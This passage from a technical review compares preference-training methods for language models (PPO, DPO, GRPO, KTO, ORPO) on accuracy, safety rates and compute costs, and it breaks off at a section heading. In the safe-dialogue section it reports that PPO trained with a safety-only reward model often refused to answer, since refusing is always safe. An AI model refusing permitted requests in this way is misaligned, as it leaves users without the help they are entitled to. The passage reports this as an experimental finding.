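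Other theory doesn't favour PPO in every case. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study simple models in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, where the reward has $d_R$ parameters and the policy has $d_P$. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and a term that both methods share, the shortfall is about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for reward-based training and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons, $d_R = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, both are 0.1 if the policy also has 100 parameters, but DPO's is 0.4 if the policy has 400. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, reward-based training has a fixed extra error, while DPO can shrink its own error by adjusting $\beta$.

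### Safe dialogue

The SafeRLHF dataset contains pairs of answers labeled for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In some runs they added a round of SFT on the safe answers in SafeRLHF. They then used separate scoring models to measure helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators, and harm, where lower scores are better.

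| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model, no preference training | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
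| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor initial results to distribution shift, a mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the policy would generate. Extra SFT reduces this mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, although some of that gain may have come directly from imitating safe answers.

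Another way to address the mismatch is iterated DPO, in which the current policy writes new answers each round, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but helpfulness hardly changed. Xu and colleagues don't explain why. The reason may be that DPO uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while PPO uses their size.

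PPO's performance also depends on which pairs the data contain. After Xu and colleagues removed all pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, below DPO's −2.86. The reward model had learned only about safety, and since refusing is always safe, the policy often refused to answer.

On HH-RLHF, the gap was much smaller. Across 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. It preferred PPO to iterated DPO by 36 to 28. Human judges also leaned towards PPO, but with a sample this small, the differences could be due to chance.

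### Programming contests

For programming, Xu and colleagues could run each program against test cases instead of using a reward model. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained CodeLlama-34B on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and generated 1,000 programs for each test problem. They checked these against the public examples and submitted up to ten to the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, compared with 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterated DPO and 0.0% after ordinary DPO. Many of the programs from ordinary DPO were meaningless fragments.

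Results on APPS, another set of programming problems, suggest that distribution shift hurts DPO. With five attempts per problem, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from CodeLlama-13B without SFT and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO solved 13.8% without SFT and 15.1% with it. PPO's 13.8% shows that the model without SFT could improve, but DPO's fixed examples were too unlike the programs that model wrote.

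However, the comparison was uneven. PPO trained on its own programs for 16 passes through the problems, and Xu and colleagues kept the best checkpoint. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and Xu and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training was already making the model worse. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but only one learning rate. The value of $\beta$ probably doesn't explain the poor results, since DPO's average score on APPS stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% at the three values tested.

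Iterated DPO's poor results may also be partly due to how Xu and colleagues built its preference pairs on APPS. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and if none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. On the hardest problems, this paired a chosen program that the model would hardly ever write with a rejected program that it had written, which brings back the distribution shift that iteration should remove.

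### How Xu and colleagues fixed PPO

PPO did even worse than iterated DPO on APPS until Xu and colleagues made three changes. The table shows the share of problems at each difficulty level that CodeLlama-34B solved with five attempts. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
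| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps update sizes steady. Suppose one program in eight passes its tests and the value function predicts a reward of 0 for all of them. The raw advantages are 10 for the passing program and 0 for the others. After normalisation they are about 2.6 and −0.4, so the update is smaller and also makes the failed programs less likely.

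Larger batches help when success is rare. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no passing program. For a batch of 512, the default size after tuning, the chance is 0.6%.

The last change slowly moves the reference model towards the current policy by averaging their parameters. A fixed reference model can keep the policy too close to the SFT model on problems that the SFT model rarely solves. Moving the reference model weakens the protection against over-optimisation, but this matters less when the reward comes from running the program rather than from a learned model.

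On HH-RLHF, all three changes together raised PPO's average score, as measured by an independent reward model, only from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.532 for the SFT model. The KL penalty mattered more. Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, losing almost half of its gain over SFT, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, even tuned PPO scored slightly below SFT at every level of APPS.

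### DPO with fresh answers

Xu and colleagues changed both the loss and the source of the answers, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, using a program to check the results, and separately on user requests, using a reward model to score the answers. They compared DPO with GRPO, which is derived from PPO. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 test and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

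| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Offline DPO trained on answers from the starting model, so its data initially matched the policy's own output. It still fell behind, which suggests that answers become less useful as the policy changes. Regenerating the answers every ten updates closed nearly all of the gap. Online DPO also matched GRPO even though it used only the order of the scores and ignored their size. This makes it less likely that ignoring score size explains why iterated DPO was so unhelpful on SafeRLHF.

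Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO refreshed its answers only once per round, far less often than in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues also skipped any maths problem for which the model had no correct answer or no incorrect one, so they never had to use a solution from elsewhere. They didn't test programming, so DPO may still have particular trouble there.

Fresh answers also seem to reduce likelihood displacement. The chosen answers didn't become much less likely in the maths runs, and adding an SFT term didn't help. But online DPO training often diverged suddenly until Lanchantin and colleagues changed a setting in the optimiser, the algorithm that applies the updates. On maths, answers could also become very short if the reference model stayed fixed.

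### PPO with old answers

The loss is probably not the main reason for PPO's lead, because PPO doesn't keep that lead when it trains on old answers. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a policy write between 1 and 64 batches of summaries of Reddit posts before training on any of them. PPO did best when it trained on each batch immediately, but its win rate fell quickly as the summaries got older. Online DPO tolerated old summaries much better and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Larger policies tolerated them better still.

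For PPO, old answers mainly slowed training. At a given KL divergence, the win rate was about the same however old the answers were. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that DPO tolerates old answers because it contrasts a good answer with a bad one. Having two answers per prompt doesn't seem to explain it, because SFT on the better of two answers also lost performance.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, both online and offline. Both settings used the same prompts and reward model, but the offline answers came from other models. With each loss, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, so GRPO lost its advantage without fresh answers. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that offline PPO performs about as well as offline DPO.

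The same loss can also teach a policy different things depending on the data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that policies trained online wrote better answers but were not especially good at picking the winner of each pair in a fixed set. Online training moved probability towards better and better answers, while offline training didn't make the winning answers more likely.

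### When offline data are enough

Part of the benefit of online training comes from the KL penalty, which needs no new labels. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, runs DPO on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on answers the policy has just written. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate was still below published results for PPO.

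Liu and colleagues closed the gap with no new answers at all. They made two changes to offline training:

- After each update, or every few updates, they replaced the reference model with a copy of the policy from one step earlier.
- They clipped each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to the range from 0.22 to 4.48 before computing the loss.

With both changes, offline DPO, KTO and GRPO matched their online versions on instruction following. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which is consistent with the benefit PPO got from a moving reference model on APPS. In a maths test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO with these changes reached 59.3% accuracy with fresh answers only every 64 steps, the same as fully online GRPO. Updating the reference model at every step made that training collapse, so it was updated every 12 to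 24 steps instead.

Liu and colleagues derive the changes from prospect theory and how people misjudge probabilities, but the experiments don't test that explanation. The method also needs suitable data. DPO did significantly worse on the quarter of answers to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, so distribution shift still matters.

There is no single best way to make the data more like the policy's own answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the choice as a setting to tune, with or without extra SFT and with answers from either the dataset or the starting model. In several cases, DPO did better on random pairs of the model's own answers than on pairs of its best and worst answers.

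Task and model size matter too. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, using preference pairs built from the models' own answers. With 1.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. Changing the DPO loss usually made much less difference than the nine-point gap between DPO and the GRPO variant. But with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO slightly outscored the GRPO variant, 34.0% to 32.5%.

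The gap also disappeared when Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. All five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of method matters most when the score depends on giving answers in the right format, as it does on GSM8K. At 7 billion parameters, offline DPO raised the GSM8K score from 75.8% to 83.9%, but Li didn't test any online method at that size.

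Offline DPO remains attractive where new answers are slow or expensive to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it to train agents for long research tasks. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs across all tasks. During DPO training, the agent learns from these earlier attempts and does no new research.

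## What PPO costs in compute and what the offline methods save

Offline training takes less compute than PPO because it keeps fewer models in memory and the policy doesn't generate new answers during training. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the models take up about 252 GB under PPO, 126 GB under DPO or KTO, and 112 GB under ORPO. The time saved depends on the task, the hardware and the software. It has shrunk since 2024 because online methods such as GRPO use one fewer model than PPO and newer software leaves the hardware idle less often.

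### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

PPO, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, involves four models. It trains the policy and the value function, or critic, and runs a frozen reference model and a frozen reward model. DPO and KTO train the policy and keep a frozen reference model. ORPO needs only the policy.

A trained parameter takes up much more memory than a frozen one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, count 16 bytes for the former and 2 for the latter. In the usual setup, the 16 bytes are 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes up 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen:

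- PPO: 2 × 112 + 2 × 14 = 252 GB
- DPO and KTO: 112 + 14 = 126 GB
- ORPO: 112 GB

These totals assume all the models are the same size and that training updates every parameter. PPO often needs less memory. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the policy and critic are often two output layers on one shared network, which would bring the total down to about 140 GB. DPO can also need less. Its pairs and reference model never change, so developers can compute the reference probabilities once, before training, and then remove the reference model from memory.

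The totals also leave out activations, the intermediate results that a model stores to compute its gradients. Online methods need a further cache while the policy generates answers. A formula in Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, gives a cache of about 0.5 MB per token for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, or 34 GB for 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Such extras can take more memory than the models themselves. When *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, memory use peaked at 89 GiB on each of eight GPUs, or 711 GiB in total.

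Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the comparison more than any of these details. It freezes the original model and trains small added matrices called adapters. If the adapters have 40 million parameters, a policy in training takes up about 15 GB instead of 112 GB. The same network can serve as the reference model when its adapters are switched off, so DPO needs no second copy. PPO with LoRA needs about 57 GB if it uses four separate networks, but about 15 GB if the policy, critic and reward model are all adapters on one network. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 method, Hydra-PPO, that combines LoRA with shared parameters in this way.

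### Arithmetic per token

For a model with $P$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2P$ operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A forward and backward pass together take about $6P$. The table uses these figures to estimate each method's compute in multiples of $P$, assuming models of equal size and one update per answer.

| Work per token | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
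|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Policy's probabilities before the update | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Reference model's probabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Reward model's score | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Critic's predictions | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Mismatched pairs for KTO's reference point | – | – | – | 4 | – |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Updating the critic | 6 | – | – | – | – |
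| Total | 22 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 6 |

By this count, PPO does 2.75 times as much arithmetic per token as DPO. If PPO makes four passes over each batch of answers, as some setups do, its total rises to $58P$. The count leaves out the part of attention's arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a standard layer shape, this part adds about 8% to the arithmetic of a forward pass at 4,096 tokens and doubles it at about 49,000.

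### Why writing answers takes so long

Writing an answer and scoring it take the same amount of arithmetic, but writing takes much longer. A model has to write one token at a time because each token depends on those before it, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes through the network in sequence. Scoring the finished answer takes one pass.

In each pass, the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of weights. An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, reads about 2 TB per second, so each pass takes at least 7 milliseconds. At the chip's top speed, the arithmetic for one token would take less than 0.05 milliseconds. Generating many answers at once helps, because each pass then reads the weights once for all of them, but the cache limits how many answers fit in memory. The batch also isn't finished until its longest answer is.

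Yan and colleagues measured GPU utilization below 40% on three types of GPU while the policy was generating text. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter policy took 181 seconds to generate a batch of answers and 43 seconds to compute the probabilities of the same text.

Training time also grows much more slowly than model size. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO took 61 hours on 64 H100 GPUs to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 93 hours to train one with 9 billion, which is 1.5 times as long for 11 times as many parameters.

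### Measured training times

Li and colleagues used eight A100s to train their policy on maths problems. Each PPO step used 1,024 answers of up to 5,120 tokens and took 582 seconds.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 181 | 31% |
| Policy's probabilities | 43 | 7% |
| Critic's predictions | 38 | 7% |
| Updating the policy | 160 | 27% |
| Updating the critic | 151 | 26% |
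| Everything else | 9 | 2% |

At this rate, 300 steps take 388 GPU-hours, or about two days on the eight GPUs. The run needed no reward model, because a program checked the answers, and no reference model, because there was no KL penalty. PPO on human preferences would normally use both and take longer.

These timings also give a rough estimate for DPO. If the answers already exist, a DPO step on the same amount of text would need a forward pass through the reference model (about 43 seconds) and a policy update (160 seconds). That is 35% of the time of a PPO step, or 135 GPU-hours for 300 steps.

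The critic accounted for about a third of the PPO step, but He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, found that removing it saved much less time. On two GPUs, PPO took 14.10 minutes per batch and GRPO, which has no critic, took 12.85, a saving of 9%. Their critic had only 1.5 billion parameters for a policy of 7 billion, whereas Li and colleagues used a critic as large as the policy. Much of the work was also the same for every method, and even repeated SFT on the policy's own best answers took 11.79 minutes per batch.

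Comparing compute figures from separate experiments is risky because their designs differ. The GRPO run in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* took an estimated 152 GPU-hours for 900 steps of 512 answers each, or 1.2 GPU-seconds per answer. The PPO run by Li and colleagues took 4.5 GPU-seconds per answer, even though its policy was smaller. But the GRPO run used H200s, which are newer and faster than A100s, and its answers may have been shorter, so the figures don't show that GRPO needs only about a quarter of the compute per answer.

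### Online training without a critic

For a 7-billion-parameter policy, dropping the critic reduces the memory for PPO's models from 252 to 140 GB. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs only the policy, so its models need no more memory than ORPO's. GRPO still spends much of its time generating answers. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an ordinary GRPO step took 82 seconds, including 48 for generating answers and 18 for grading them.

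In exchange, GRPO needs several answers to each prompt, and it learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct 43% of the time. Larger groups slow training. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, doubling the number of answers raised the training time of the 9-billion-parameter model from 93 to 173 hours.

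Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, examined when a critic is worth its cost. A critic makes updates less noisy, but errors in its predictions can push them in the wrong direction. Larger batches average out the noise but not the errors. Wei and colleagues estimate how closely an update from $B$ answers matches the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

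Here $c$ is the match for the average update and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1000$. With 64 answers, the result is 0.50 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 4,096 answers, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The results are equal at 1,500 answers.

Their experiments with language models followed a similar pattern. On maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO generally led at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up at batches of 256 to 1,024 answers, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO needed batches of 2,048 to catch up. The critic justified its extra compute on small compute budgets, but once GRPO had caught up, it needed less compute for similar results. PPO had some help on the maths problems, because Wei and colleagues pretrained the critic and showed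 it the correct answer and a solution. On the terminal tasks, they trained only once per setting.

Li and colleagues saved compute in another way, by freezing the critic and also using it to supply the rewards. This reduced the compute for 300 training steps from 388 to 281 GPU-hours, with an average test score of 41.1% compared with PPO's 41.8%. It also freed 9.4 GB on each GPU. The byte count predicts 7.0 GB of that, and activations account for the rest. But preparing the critic took 939 GPU-hours, and it would take about nine runs to save that much. The preparation also produced the starting policy, so the critic doesn't account for all 939 GPU-hours.

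### Overlapping the stages of PPO

Yan and colleagues' system, OPPO, makes PPO faster without removing any of its models. The reward model starts processing an answer while the policy is still generating it. OPPO also starts a few more answers than the batch needs, updates the policy once enough have finished, and carries the rest over to the next step.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy on eight H200s, PPO reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300, or 307 GPU-hours instead of 573. Across all tasks and models, training was 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. Carrying over unfinished answers saved 36% of the time on its own, and early scoring saved 17%. Average scores on standard benchmarks stayed within half a point of those from ordinary PPO.

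The baseline for these speed-ups was TRL, a widely used training library. The gain over frameworks built for speed was smaller. An OPPO step took 100 seconds, compared with 110 for AReaL and 120 for the faster of two VeRL setups. Better software would therefore also save some of the time that DPO saves over a basic PPO setup.

Developers can also avoid waiting by training asynchronously, so that some GPUs generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the policy while others update the current one. In a test by Yan and colleagues, a delay of five steps slowed learning and lowered the final quality. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that old answers harm online DPO less than PPO.

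### What the offline figures leave out

The estimate of 135 GPU-hours for DPO assumes that the answers already exist. If the policy has to generate them first, that adds about 121 GPU-hours, for a total of 256, or about two-thirds of PPO's 388. But developers can reuse the answers when they try different settings. Ten DPO runs on the same answers would take about 1,470 GPU-hours, including the time to generate them. Ten PPO runs would take 3,880, because the policy generates new answers in each run.

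Offline training also requires people or another model to judge the answers. This isn't more labelling than PPO requires if its reward model needs the same pairs. But once developers have a reward model, they can use it to score any number of new answers, while an offline method learns only from the labelled ones. If a program can check the answers, online training needs no human labels.

Offline data also become less useful as the policy changes, so developers may need to generate new answers. If they do this every ten updates, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in some runs, the policy still has to generate as many answers as in fully online training. But it can generate ten batches at a time, so the GPUs are idle less often.

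Published compute figures usually cover a single run, but finding good settings takes several. For example, He and colleagues tried five strengths of the KL penalty for PPO and six for GRPO, and still found PPO sensitive to its settings. Five runs like the one by Li and colleagues would take 1,940 GPU-hours. Even with a 1-billion-parameter policy, which took about 20 GPU-hours per PPO run, Brown and colleagues lacked the resources for a large search or many repeats. Offline methods need tuning too, but each attempt uses less compute.

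### Offline training on a narrow task

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to compare two accounts of the same event and extract the statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one. Three passes through the data with LoRA took about 11 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO, each on one H100. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, five to ten times as much as DPO.

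DPO takes roughly three times as much compute as SFT, close to the estimate from counting operations. LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so a forward and backward pass takes about $4P$ operations per token instead of $6P$. DPO also runs the reference model, which adds $2P$, and processes two answers instead of one, for a total of about $12P$ compared with $4P$ for SFT.

SFT used the least compute of the three methods and improved the results most. The dataset contained correct extractions for the model to imitate. For DPO, Hossain and Karmaker took the rejected answers from a 1-billion-parameter model or generated them artificially, so these answers may not have matched the mistakes the larger models made.

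On a narrow task, fresh answers may add little if the dataset already has good examples of the kinds of prompts the model will face. They matter more when the policy has to find good answers by trial and error. Besta and colleagues point out that DPO can't directly explore beyond its dataset. Before starting online training, developers can try an offline run and look at the policy's answers to held-out prompts. If the policy makes kinds of mistakes that the dataset doesn't cover, training on fresh answers is more likely to be worth the extra compute.

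## What KTO and ORPO change, and how they fail

KTO and ORPO each change a part of DPO that causes problems. KTO gives little weight to answers whose implicit reward is already very high or very low. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it can leave correct, difficult examples unlearned. ORPO adds supervised training on the chosen answers, which keeps them likely but teaches the policy any faults they contain. In most side-by-side tests, KTO has done about as well as DPO or better. ORPO's results have been weaker, especially on unfamiliar safety prompts. Few experiments have directly tested whether either method overfits, so this is less clear.

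### How KTO's gradient fades

Let $z$ be an answer's log-ratio minus the reference point. KTO raises the probability of a good answer, or lowers that of a bad one, with a weight of

$$\lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

The table shows this weight and DPO's at $\beta = 0.1$, each as a share of its maximum. For DPO, $z$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's.

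| $z$ | KTO, good answer | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 3% | 99% |
| −20 | 42% | 88% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 42% | 12% |
| 50 | 3% | 1% |

Suppose a user presses thumbs up on the bleach answer by mistake, while many other examples train the policy to avoid such advice. Once the answer's $z$ has fallen to −50, KTO gives the wrong label almost no weight. DPO would give nearly full weight to a pair that the policy ranks this badly.

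But KTO ignores correct labels in the same way when they conflict with the rest of the data, for example when they mark rare exceptions to a general rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can therefore underfit, and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, an answer at −50 keeps 94% of the maximum weight.

The protection is also missing at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and right and wrong labels have the same weight. KTO ignores a wrong label only after other examples have moved the answer's probability far enough against the label.

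One experiment suggests that the fading gradient helps. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with one shaped like DPO's, which keeps a high weight on badly ranked answers. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 43.2% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They didn't vary the number of wrong labels, so the result doesn't show that the fading gradient helps by protecting against them.

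KTO also handles disagreement between labellers differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset includes both opinions. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A, B remains the more likely answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update always favours the majority's answer in this two-answer case, if good and bad labels have equal weight and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

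The proof also implies that KTO has no finite stopping point, because the update favours A whatever the two probabilities already are. A 51% majority pushes the policy in the same direction as a 99% majority, only more slowly. DPO stops at a margin that reflects how divided the labellers were, but KTO loses that information if training continues long enough.

### The reference point

KTO estimates its reference point from mismatched prompts and answers. Suppose a small batch contains questions about wool, tax, pasta and chess. The training code pairs the wool question with the tax answer, the tax question with the pasta answer, and so on. If the log-ratios for these four pairs are +3, −1, +2 and 0, the reference point is their average, 1.

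KTO estimates its reference point from answers paired with the wrong prompts. Correctly matched answers would be a poor guide because people often selected them for being especially good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios. But the mismatched answers will make the estimate too low if training makes the text of bad answers less likely after any prompt. After SFT on the same good answers, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can then skip calculating it. In their UltraFeedback test, fixing the reference point at zero lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH.

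*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that KTO doesn't directly optimise its stated loss, because no gradient flows through the reference point. This could in principle interfere with convergence.

### Unbalanced labels

Users might give ten thumbs down for every thumbs up. If every example had equal weight, the bad ones would dominate training, which would mostly lower the probabilities of bad answers without specifying which answers should become more likely.

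Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting examples so that the good ones count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. With ten bad examples for every good one, each good example should have 10 to 15 times the weight of each bad one. In their tests on Llama-7B, KTO still did better than DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples and raised the weight of the rest to as much as 13.3.

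A larger weight also magnifies mistakes. With a weight of 13.3, an accidental thumbs up counts 13.3 times as much. The best balance also varies by dataset. It was 4:3 on a mixture of three datasets, but 1:1 on UltraFeedback. Halving the weight of good examples in the balanced UltraFeedback data lowered KTO's BBH accuracy from 52.6% to 30.5%.

### KTO's results in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those in the dataset. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble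 and invent whole conversations.

The table shows results after training a 7-billion-parameter SFT model for one pass through UltraFeedback. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. The last column is a win rate without length correction.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
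| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

KTO improved maths the most but lowered the TydiQA score by five points. It kept most of its gains when trained on only one answer from each pair.

Human judges also favoured KTO in a separate test with Mistral-7B. They preferred the KTO model's answers to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answers. Each figure comes from 214 comparisons.

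Likelihood displacement can still occur with KTO. KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, but if the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers both fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise, and they conclude that no loss is best for every setting.

### ORPO's two terms

The gradient of the odds-ratio term, which ORPO adds to the SFT loss, is

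$$-\frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{odds}_w/\mathrm{odds}_l}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathrm{odds}_w$ and $\mathrm{odds}_l$ are the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. In the earlier jumper example, $P_\theta$ was 0.61 for the cold-water answer and 0.37 for the bleach answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the SFT term pushes the cold-water answer up with a weight of 1, and the odds-ratio term adds 0.07. The bleach answer gets a downward push of only 0.04.

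This small push may not be enough, because SFT on chosen answers also raises rejected ones. If a change that raises the log-probability of the cold-water answer by 1 also raises that of the bleach answer by more than about 0.04, the bleach answer becomes more likely overall.

Hong and colleagues saw this balance shift when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely, but the rejected ones didn't become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, so a strong penalty can bring likelihood displacement back despite the SFT term.

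### Imitation without a reference model

For a single preference pair, ORPO's loss is lowest when the policy assigns a probability of 1 to every token in the chosen answer. This avoids one of DPO's failures, in which most of the probability goes to an answer that nobody judged. But it also rewards the policy for memorising the chosen answer word for word.

ORPO's SFT term trains the policy to copy every chosen answer, even if it is only the less bad of two. If one answer to a medical question contains a dangerous error and the other a minor one, ORPO trains the policy to reproduce the minor error. KTO has a similar problem when developers turn pairs into separate labels, because this labels the less bad answer as good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

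Without a reference model, the policy can also drift on prompts unlike those in the data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that SimPO, another method without a reference model, needs special care to avoid overfitting and can never be trained to convergence. Unlike SimPO, ORPO at least has an SFT term.

KTO without a reference model scored higher than ORPO on three of the four tests in the table, so dropping the reference model doesn't have to give results as weak as ORPO's in the UltraFeedback test. But this version of KTO was more sensitive to the weights on good and bad examples.

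### ORPO's results in 2024

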